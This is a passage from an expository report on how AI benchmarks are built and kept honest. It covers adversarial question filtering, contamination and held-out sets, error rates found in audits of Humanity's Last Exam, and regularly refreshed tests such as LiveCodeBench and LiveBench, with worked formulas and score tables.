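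If someone can't answer a question after half an hour of searching, the answer probably isn't easy to find online, so a model is less likely to have read it in training. But this filter doesn't remove questions that models can already answer. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when GPQA came out. If GPT-4 had been one of HLE's filter models, HLE's rule would have discarded most of the questions that GPT-4 could reliably answer.

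Like HLE, OpenAI's SimpleQA and BrowseComp name the models used to filter their questions. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the writers tried to write questions that GPT-4 would get wrong. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and its writers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't answer the questions.

The choice of filter model affects which questions survive. *DRBENCHER* (2026) presents a program that generates questions that require an AI agent to identify something, look up its properties and do a calculation. The researchers filtered the questions with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, then repeated the filtering with a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick. Of the questions that passed the first filter, 78.8% also passed the second, so the weaker model eliminated about a fifth of the questions that the stronger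 one had failed. Luck may explain some of these, but models also differ in what they know, so a builder who relies on one filter model will keep some questions that others can already answer.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge whose builders kept only the questions that five filter models all failed. They chose models with freely downloadable parameters so that the filter would be independent of the commercial models they planned to compare.

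### What filtering does about contamination

Adversarial filtering removes every item that a filter model answers correctly, whether the model worked out the answer or had seen it in training. The filter can therefore remove memorized items without identifying which ones were memorized. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items and one filter model, which can solve 500 of them unaided. Of the other 500, 100 have leaked into the model's training data, and it recalls the answers to 60. The filter removes 560 items and keeps 440. The finished test still includes the 40 leaked items whose answers the model failed to recall, which make up 9% of it.

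Those 40 items are a risk because another model, or a larger version of the same one, may have memorized them. Some of the other 400 may also have leaked into the training data of models that weren't used for filtering. A benchmark builder can reduce both risks by filtering with several models trained on different data, as HLE did. This doesn't protect against later leaks, because once the items and their answers are public, developers may collect them as training data for new models.

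Filtered tests are especially vulnerable to such leaks, because when a model fails most of the items unaided, its score can rise more from memorized answers. Suppose a model solves 5% of a filtered test unaided and has memorized the answers to 60% of the leaked items it would otherwise fail. By the formula from the first section, its score more than doubles to 10.7% if a tenth of the items leak, and rises to 62% if they all do.

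Filtering can expose questions before publication. Every question tried for HLE was sent to commercial models, and GPT-4o also received the contributor's answer to judge the responses. If the organisers used OpenAI's ordinary service, the company's servers handled both the questions and the answers, probably including those that later went into the private set. This doesn't mean that OpenAI kept them or trained on them. Private benchmarks face the same problem when they test hosted models, but here it affects every candidate question. Builders who filter with open models, as in FACTS, can avoid it by running the models on their own machines.

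### Protecting the questions after publication

Because anyone can train on the published questions, the *Nature* paper on HLE lists models released after the benchmark separately from earlier ones. A model's release date shows whether its developer could have had access to the finished questions, but not whether the model was trained on them. One of the paper's sample questions, about a small bone in hummingbirds' tails, is probably the one whose answer people have debated online, as described in the first section.

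The private set offers a better check. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains that the organisers withhold it to detect overfitting in case the public questions leak into training data. Both sets went through the same filter models and reviewers, so they should be closer in difficulty than the public and commercial parts of SWE-bench Pro. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets still requires enough private questions. With 500 questions and a score of about 25%, for instance, the gap would have to exceed roughly 4 points to stand out from chance. Phan and colleagues have since gathered a second private set from late contributions and plan a regularly updated version of the benchmark, HLE-Rolling.

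A builder may want both a canary string and a held-out set. The canary string takes much less work and may keep the published files out of training data, but only the held-out set can show how far a leak has raised a score.

Held-out questions are useful only if researchers report results on them. WinoGrande never published the answers to its test questions. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), researchers therefore report scores on the 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public.

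## What filtering does to accuracy, fairness and coverage

Benchmark builders keep the questions that a filter model gets wrong, since those seem hard. But a model is also marked wrong on questions with incorrect answer keys, often for giving the right answer, so filtering keeps nearly all of the faulty questions while discarding many sound ones. It also lowers the filter models' scores relative to equally good models and leaves a test that covers only part of its subject.

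### How a few faulty questions become many

Suppose a benchmark builder collects 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have the wrong answer in the key, and discards every question where a filter model's answer matches the key. The model matches the key on 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the builder discards 760 and keeps 190. It matches on only 2% of the 50 faulty questions, because it would have to make the same mistake as the question writer, so the builder discards one and keeps 49. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 20% (49 of 239).

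In general, let e be the share of faulty candidates, s the share of sound questions on which the filter model matches the key, and t the share of faulty ones on which it does. The faulty share of the finished test is then

e(1 − t) / [e(1 − t) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

A better filter model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound questions and still hardly any of the faulty ones.

| Sound questions the filter model gets right | Questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
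|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 524 | 49 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 239 | 49 | 20.5% |
| 90% | 144 | 49 | 34.0% |
| 98% | 68 | 49 | 72.1% |

Faulty questions also limit how high a model can score without having seen the answers. On the test with 239 questions, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 80%, because its answers to 49 of them are marked wrong. A score far above that would suggest that the model had seen the answer key, as would success on the near-impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

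Reviewers can bring the faulty share back to 5% if they catch 39 of the 49 faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones. They have only 239 questions to check instead of 1,000, but these take the longest to check. HLE's brief first-round reviews were not designed to be that thorough.

Writers may also introduce errors if they can revise a question until the models fail it, as HLE's contributors could. If a revision accidentally makes the answer key wrong, the writer sees the models fail, just as they would on a good, hard question.

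### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a review of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its agent Crow and independent specialists to compare the official answers to 321 text-only questions with published research. The research contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. Whether it supported the remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

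One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. A filter model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong, and the question would have passed the filter.

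FutureHouse blamed the organisers' demand for questions that models fail, which it believed had encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted version of the set.

The benchmark's team responded with a second review of selected biology, chemistry and health questions. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. They argue that other tests at this level show similar disagreement and that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. They report that the rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

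On that account, the counting rule explains most of the difference between 29% and 18%, but the two reviews covered different questions. An expert who disagrees with an answer may also be mistaken, as may several experts who accept it. Even at the lower figure, specialists don't agree on an answer to nearly one in five of these questions, although the organisers had asked for questions with a single, objectively correct answer. Neither review covered the mathematics questions, where reviewers can often settle an answer by proof.

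The largest correction so far, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 public questions, in every subject. The work was done at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Leading models then made eight attempts at each question to help identify suspicious cases, and internal reviewers made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

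When a question seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections that preserved what it was meant to test. Other reviewers then chose between the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the team lacked the expertise. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question may be uncertain because of its subject, even if nobody found a fault in it.

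It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the exam was wrong. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many revisions did matter. If scores on all other questions stayed the same, then

gain on the whole test = share of questions changed × gain on those questions

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. The first gain is 26% of the second. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So Zhai and colleagues probably changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only repaired notation, while some of the uncertain questions may also be faulty.

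One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The task was to say how often the draft is accepted if both models are the same. In theory the acceptance rate is 1, but the key gave a lower rate because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. In a medical question, the key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the source of a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye. A filter model that gave the textbook answers would have been marked wrong on both questions, so the filter would have kept them.

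| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
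| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's score but did not change the ranking, except to break a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They also changed some of the gaps between models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The faults had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. In HLE, each model states how confident it is in its answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence departs from the model's actual success rate. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of the confident answers that were wrong according to the original key were right.

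The gains of 30 to 40 points on the changed questions may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also had an interest in the outcome, but four of the other six models gained more on the whole test than its own Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points.

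The results of all such audits depend on the reviewers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students in physics examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on four benchmarks, including 98 from HLE, to decide whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students independently reviewed 84 of the HLE cases and disagreed on 24. In all 24, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader or the model. When specialists disagree this often, one reviewer per question is not enough to establish an error rate.

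### Why filter models score lower than their equals

A filtered test is unfair to the model used to filter it, even if every question is sound. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 questions, with 450 solved by both. A third model, C, solves the same 600 questions as A plus 50 more. If the builder keeps only the 400 questions that A fails, A scores 0, B scores 150 and C scores 50, although A and B did equally well on the full set and C did best.

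| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 600 removed | The 400 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (filter model) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 75% | 37.5% |
| C | 65% | 100% | 12.5% |

Models A and B are equally good, but B leads by 37.5 points on the published test. C is the best of the three but scores a third as much as B, because the builder removed most of the questions C can answer.

In practice, as on HLE, a filter model scores a little above zero on a second run because its answers vary. If it solves question i with probability qᵢ on each run, its expected score on the questions it failed once is

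Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

Suppose A always solves 540 of the 1,000 questions, never solves 340, and solves each of the other 120 half the time. It still averages 600. After one filtering run, the test contains the 340 questions it can't solve and about 60 of the 120 uncertain ones. On a second run, A solves about 30 of these 400 and scores 7.5% without having improved. If the builder kept only questions that A had failed twice, the expected score would fall to about 4%.

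So when a chart compares a new model with an old one that was used to filter the questions, part of the apparent progress comes from the filtering. A fairer baseline would be an older model that wasn't used as a filter and isn't closely related to one that was.

### Eighteen models as filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects by applying AFLite, the filtering algorithm behind WinoGrande, to four existing datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. The researchers used each of 18 language models in turn to supply the filter's embeddings, then tested all 18 on every filtered dataset. They repeated both the training and the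 filtering three times and averaged the results.

They also changed the algorithm to train its classifiers only on questions kept separate from the test questions. With most filter models, the first round alone removed more than half of the test questions.

Stronger filter models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three labels. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

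The models' ranking changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Chance would produce some of this change when strong and weak models end up with similar scores. On a filtered test of 500 questions, for example, models a point or two apart could easily swap ranks. On the two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues then compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered with that model. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places, and none rose. The tested model and the filter model had the same pretrained base, but the researchers had tuned them separately. A later model built on a filter model's base may therefore suffer from the same bias, even if its developer has tuned it differently.

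The experiments also support the argument about faulty questions. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and the original builders had accepted it if at least three agreed. The stronger the filter model, the less the labellers had agreed on the questions that survived. Agreement was consistently high on the questions removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In all three cases, a comparison of models on the filtered test depends heavily on questions whose answers people dispute.

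Adversarial NLI, where people write questions to fool a model, shows a similar bias against the model used to build it. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Random guessing would have scored higher, so its low score reflects how the writers chose the questions.

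These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most were designed to classify text rather than write it. The size of the effect could be quite different in current chatbots, but the cause is the same wherever a builder discards the questions a particular model gets right. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, as HLE's organisers later did, which may spread the disadvantage more evenly. That wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because filtering with each of the models favoured such questions.

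### Does a filtered test measure an ability?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering. They consider a benchmark valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. A reading test must therefore cover the full range of skills that reading requires. Filtering can remove questions that test essential skills because the filter model has already mastered those skills. For instance, if the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, and a later model could be much worse at negation while losing few points.

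Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering rewards models that are "different without being better", as B is in the example above. A developer could aim for this by avoiding the data used to train the filter model, so that the new model makes different mistakes. They also note that anyone could make an imperfect model look hopeless by testing it only on questions it gets wrong.

Defenders of adversarial collection start from the failures of ordinary tests. Bowman and Dahl cite four problems listed in the documentation of Dynabench, a platform on which people try to fool models: benchmarks saturate, they contain accidental clues, researchers tune their models to them, and high scores can mislead. Models had matched or beaten people on popular language tests but still failed simple examples of the same skills. Dynabench's remedy is for a broad group of people to keep looking for such failures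 as new models arrive.

Bowman and Dahl accept the complaints but reject filtering as the remedy. They would rather build harder and larger tests, check the labels more carefully and have experts fill gaps in coverage. By their own figures, this can be expensive. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many questions. Their optimistic estimate is that 500,000 simple questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. A filtered test avoids much of this expense because it leaves out questions that every strong model can answer.

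Research on training gives the defenders only limited support. Phang and colleagues cite one study in which models improved after training on adversarial questions collected over many rounds. Other studies found that such training improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on other kinds of data. Even questions that are useful for training may not belong in a fair test.

Bowman and Dahl do see a place for adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests. People would try to fool several models, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid questions that each one got wrong. This would avoid the unfairness in the example of A, B and C, since every model would face questions aimed at its own weaknesses. It would cost more than a fixed test, because people would have to write new questions for each new model.

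The objection is strongest when people use a filtered test to rank models or estimate how often they succeed. A collection of a model's confirmed failures works well for finding out whether the model still has serious weaknesses and what kind they are, and it doesn't need to represent the whole subject to do so.

### What a low score means

A filtered test reflects the weaknesses its filter models had when the questions were selected. HLE consists largely of questions that a few models from 2024 failed, written by people who wanted the models to fail. We can't tell from a new model's 20% score on HLE whether it would answer most ordinary questions in the same subjects correctly. In the example, Model C scores 12.5% on the filtered test but solves 65% of the original questions, and nobody could work out the second figure from the first.

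A builder could supply the missing information by keeping the discarded questions and testing each model on a random sample of them. In the example, the filter removed 60% of the questions, so

success on all questions = 0.6 × success on removed questions + 0.4 × success on kept questions

For C, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65. For HLE, even this calculation would cover only questions that people submitted to defeat the models, which are hardly typical of academic work.

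Scores for single subjects need the same caution. Zhai and colleagues compared models' scores on the changed questions before and after correction, and found the largest gains in physics and in biology and medicine. Some of the models' apparent weakness in these fields had come from errors in the exam. Even a corrected chemistry score wouldn't measure how often a model answers a laboratory's routine questions correctly. The laboratory would need to test the model on a sample of those questions, including the easy ones that a filter removes.

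## Questions newer than the model

A refreshed benchmark regularly adds or swaps in items newer than the training cutoffs of the models it tests. A model can't have trained on an item written after its cutoff, so the leaked share f in the first section's formula is zero, and none of the score comes from memorized items. The builder doesn't have to hide the items for long or discard the ones that some model can answer. But the builder has to keep adding new items, and each one is safe only for models that finished training before it appeared.

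### From contest problem to score

LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark that applies this principle directly. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, took its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Thousands of people attempt each contest problem, so an unclear description or a wrong answer tends to come to light early. The procedure has four steps:

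1. Collect each problem with its tests and any published solutions, and record the date of the contest. LeetCode keeps its full tests hidden, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs.
2. Find the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published one, use the release date.
3. Score the model on problems from after that date. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every test.
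4. To compare several models, use only problems that are newer than all of their cutoffs.

The last step can remove much of the benchmark. The June 2024 version has 511 problems, from contests between May 2023 and May 2024. To include DeepSeek models released in September 2023, the team had to drop problems from earlier months, which left 349. At about 40 new problems a month, a model with a cutoff three months ago could be tested on only about 120, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of ±9 points.

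Unlike benchmarks that retire old problems, LiveCodeBench keeps them because they are still new to older models and because researchers can compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff.

### Other ways to renew a test

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, drawing on recent mathematics contests, news articles, film synopses, public datasets and abstracts of new research papers. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into an abstract, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key, so no person or model has to judge the result. The benchmark leaves out open-ended requests, such as writing a travel guide, because they have no single correct answer.

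Each monthly update is meant to replace about a sixth of LiveBench's 1,000 questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. The new questions stay private for a month. The first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132.

Unlike LiveCodeBench, LiveBench gives every model the same questions, whatever its training cutoff. The 2024 version included contest problems from 2023, which newer models could have seen, although the team had changed the wording and the order of the answers. The paper's title originally described the benchmark as "contamination-free" but was later changed to the more accurate "contamination-limited".

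Two benchmarks from 2025 collect newer tasks like those in SWE-bench. Both teams automated the software setup for each task, which used to take people a lot of time. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 code changes on GitHub, and basic checks left about 153,400 candidates. A language model then wrote installation instructions, and the system ran each task's tests before and after the fix, much as SWE-bench Pro's builders did. The system found working instructions for at least one task in 31% of the projects. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 form the benchmark. The team runs every model itself, five times, with the same agent software. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks' fault reports are older than the model's release.

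Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on faults reported between January 2024 and April 2025. Older code often breaks if the installer fetches the newest versions of the libraries it needs. Zhang, He and colleagues solved this in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) by limiting the installer to versions that existed when the code was written.

ArxivRoll, described by Liang, Yu and colleagues in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, uses each test only once. Every six months, a program takes passages from new research papers and shuffles their sentences, removes some of them or cuts the passage short. The model must choose the right order, the missing sentences or the continuation. After the round, the researchers publish the test and mark it as expired. Others can then check the results but shouldn't use the test for new models.

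| Benchmark | Source of items | Planned updates | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | As contests take place | 511 problems by May 2024 | Tests |
| LiveBench | Contests, news, papers, datasets and generated puzzles | Monthly | 1,000 questions, about a sixth new each time | Known answers or rules |
| SWE-rebench | Fixed faults in Python projects | Continuous | 294 tasks at launch | The projects' own tests |
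| SWE-bench-Live | Fixed faults in Python projects | Monthly | 1,319 tasks at launch | The projects' own tests |
| ArxivRoll | New research papers | Every six months | Three task types in eight fields | Exact match |

A benchmark's planned updates may never happen. *Position* (2026) used LiveBench results that included recent updates and covered 58 models and 21 datasets in seven categories. LiveBench originally had 18 tasks in six categories, so it has grown since 2024, but *Position* doesn't date the latest update. The ArxivRoll paper, published at a 2026 conference, reports results only for the round labelled 2024b. Those results include models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, for which papers from 2024 may not have been new. The papers on LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live date from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether updates continued into 2026. Anyone relying on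 such a leaderboard should check the date of its newest items, because it becomes an ordinary public test once the updates stop.

### Drops after training cutoffs

The clearest drops in score come from 2024, for models now long out of date. According to Jain and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches the training cutoff OpenAI gave. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

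Harder problems probably don't explain the sharp drop in DeepSeek's scores. GPT-4-Turbo had a stated cutoff of April 2023, so every problem in the benchmark was new to it, and its scores didn't change drastically from month to month. If the LeetCode problems had suddenly become much harder, its scores should have fallen too. All the models' scores were fairly stable on AtCoder problems, so the leak seems to have come mainly from LeetCode. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed higher scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

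White and colleagues cite another study from this period, in which models did much worse on CodeForces problems published after their training cutoffs. On older problems, their success was closely linked to how often a problem appeared on GitHub. This link is useful evidence because a problem's age alone wouldn't produce it, although people may also post easy problems more often.

The evidence from 2025 is weaker. Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while the 12 other entries rose by an average of 0.9 points. But the published percentages imply only 117 tasks in January and 105 in the later period, so the standard error of the difference could be as much as 6 points, and GPT-4.1's drop may be chance. The comparison also isn't a true before-and-after test, because the team chose the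 periods by the date of the fault report and not by the model's cutoff.

SWE-bench-Live produced a much larger gap. With the same agent software and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of the new benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are overfitted to the older test, but their results suggest that much of the gap could come from larger fixes. The model solved 48% of the new tasks when the fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% when the fix touched three or more files, and none when it touched seven or more. The average fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 102.6 lines, far more than many tasks in SWE-bench Verified need.

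They also divided the new tasks by project. Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of the others, even though the other projects were generally smaller. That difference is about 1.3 times its standard error. Claude's success rate stayed fairly steady from early 2024 to early 2025. If it had memorised many of the older fixes, it should have done better on the earlier tasks.

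### How much of a drop is memory?

A score can fall after a model's cutoff because the older items had leaked, but also because the newer items are harder. Suppose a model scores 60% on items from before its cutoff and 48% on items from after it. Several models with later cutoffs take the same test. Both groups of items are older than their cutoffs, and their average falls from 70% to 66%. Then

unexplained drop = (60 − 48) − (70 − 66) = 12 − 4 = 8 points

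The other models' 4-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the newer items are. Memorization may account for the remaining 8 points, but this calculation can't prove it.

The correction works best if the comparison models have similar scores to the model in question. Near the top of the scale, a small drop can hide a large change in difficulty. If the comparison models had fallen from 90% to 86%, their drop would still be 4 points, but they would be failing 40% more often. One way to allow for this is to measure the change in log-odds:

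log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score. On this scale, the change in difficulty that takes a model from 90% to 86% would take one at 60% down to about 51%. That accounts for more than 9 of the 12 points and leaves fewer than 3. In the original example, where the comparison models fell from 70% to 66%, the same method leaves about 7.5 points, close to the simple answer.

Leaks can instead make the 8-point figure too low. Older items have had more time to spread online, so the comparison models may have memorised more of them than of the newer ones, and part of their 4-point drop would then come from memory. A model with a cutoff before both groups of items avoids this problem, as GPT-4-Turbo did for LiveCodeBench, but such models are usually older and weaker.

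The model may also lack recent knowledge. A programming task from this year may use a library that didn't exist when the model's training ended. Models with later cutoffs may know the library, so comparing the model's drop in score with theirs doesn't correct for this disadvantage. The resulting failures reflect a real weakness rather than the loss of an unfair advantage from having seen older questions in training.

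The sample also has to be large enough. Before any correction, the 12-point drop has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 items in each group and about 3.5 points with 400.

ArxivRoll shows what can go wrong without a correction for difficulty. It compares a model's accuracy on an established public test, P, with its accuracy on a new test in the same field, N. For one pair of tests, its measure of overestimation is

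2(P − N) / (P + N)

A model that scores 60% on the public test and 30% on the new one gets 0.67. Liang and colleagues read a high value as a sign of contamination or overfitting. But answering exam questions and reordering sentences are different tasks, and a model with no leaked items in its training data could easily be worse at one than the other.

Some of the low scores on the new test may reflect the limit on response length rather than ability. On the computer science passages, Qwen3-8B chose the right order 31.0% of the time and the larger Qwen3-14B only 4.7%. Guessing among four orders would give 25%. Each response could be at most 50 tokens long, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning could have run out of space before it answered. That would lower N and make the model look more contaminated.

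### Questions about the future

A contest problem already has a solution when the benchmark's builder collects it, and a programming task based on a past fault has a public fix. Forecasting tests go further by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month. The model gives a probability, and the builder waits for the outcome. There is no answer to leak, so it wouldn't matter if the developer had logged every question. This makes forecasting the strongest form of the defence, provided that the outcome is still open. An economic statistic that officials have calculated but not yet published doesn't meet that condition, because somebody already knows it.

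Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, list ForecastBench and FutureX among the benchmarks that build questions from recent web data and update every week or month. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so a model may be obsolete before its answer to a question about next year's harvest can be checked. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1. Builders can use questions that resolve within days, but the results then provide less evidence about longer-range forecasting.

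Chance is a further problem, because a good forecast can look wrong. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Model A's forecast is 0.7 and model B's is 0.6. If the event happens, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.16. If it doesn't, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.36, so the less accurate model gets the better score three times in ten. Over many questions like this one, A's average score is only 0.01 lower, and it takes about 320 independent questions for that lead to match the usual 95% margin of error. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

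To avoid the wait, a builder can ask about events that have already happened but are newer than the model's cutoff. The results are available at once, but a model that can search the web may find them. Restricting the search to older pages helps only if their dates are right and the pages haven't changed since. For example, an article from before an election may now have a link to the result beside it. The model may also recall the outcome if its cutoff is later than the builder thinks.

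DBench-Bio, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to biology. A language model turns the abstract of each new paper into a question and an answer, for example about whether and how a protein regulates some feature of a cell. The first questions came from papers of December 2025 and January 2026 in 12 fields, and the pipeline supports monthly updates. The benchmark tests each model only on papers that appeared after its release. The researchers date each paper by the day it entered PubMed, a database of medical research, because they consider this a better guide to when it became public than the official publication date.

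Even so, researchers know their result long before that, and may have described it in a talk or an early draft online. The answers are also harder to score than predictions about an election. A language model rates each response from 1 to 5 against the original finding, so a sensible hypothesis that differs from the paper's could lose marks. Yang and colleagues had three biologists check a sample of the questions and ratings, and found that the model's judgements matched the biologists' closely enough to replace those of a human expert.

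### Comparing one round with the next

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constantly updated benchmarks take a lot of work and make it hard to track progress. If a model scored 70% in March and a newer one scores 68% in September, the newer model may be worse or the September questions may be harder. The simplest solution is to run the old model on the September questions. If it scores 62%, the newer model is 6 points ahead on questions that are new to both.

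Re-running models costs money and is possible only while the old ones are available. LiveBench limits the cost by keeping no more than 50 models on its leaderboard and testing them on about 200 questions each month. A builder could instead compare the models on items kept in both rounds. This is cheaper, but the newer model may have trained on the shared items if they were public between March and September. Keeping them private would reduce the risk but bring the drawbacks of any private test.

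White and colleagues report that the ranking of models hardly changed after either of LiveBench's first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. Most of the questions stayed the same each time, which weakens this as evidence of consistency. To test whether new questions rank models the same way as old ones, the team would have to compare scores on the new questions alone. Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates, but LiveBench replaces easy tasks with harder ones, so the drop isn't a sign of contamination.

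### When new items aren't new enough

Refreshing a benchmark works only in subjects that keep producing new questions with checkable answers. Programming contests do, but LiveCodeBench had to leave out problems with images and those with several correct answers. A field without regular contests, published results or dated records would need experts to write new questions for every round.

Automation increases the supply of tasks but makes their quality harder to control. SWE-rebench trained a language model to imitate the engineers who had reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the model's labels matched theirs 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% of the time on whether the description was clear. About 80% of those descriptions had the same label, so always giving that label would have done about as well. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge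 that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score.

The dates can also be wrong. A developer's stated cutoff may cover the main training data but not material added in later tuning. SWE-rebench and DBench-Bio use the model's release date instead, which is safer but rules out more items. Even a release date doesn't help if the developer later updates a hosted model without changing its name.

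A recent date also doesn't guarantee that an item is original. Contest writers reuse ideas, and some of LiveBench's logic puzzles come from a program that puts new names and clues into the same format. Angulo and colleagues point out that a model may do well on newly written word problems but fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant detail. They recommend choosing such changes before the test and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model relies on a familiar pattern.

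Once a round of questions is published, any model trained afterwards may have seen it, and a developer that releases models often could train on each round soon after it appears. LiveBench protects its newest questions from web crawlers by delaying their publication for a month, but the developers of hosted models receive them during the first test. Even when a question is newer than the model, the model may be able to look up a published solution during the test.

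## Tests with open internet access: changing websites and answers found online

Many newer benchmarks allow internet access because they measure how well AI agents use a browser or a command line. Some run in a live environment, meaning a real website, service or data feed that the benchmark's builder doesn't control. Its contents keep changing, so an answer that a model memorised in training can become wrong.

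### Tasks on real websites

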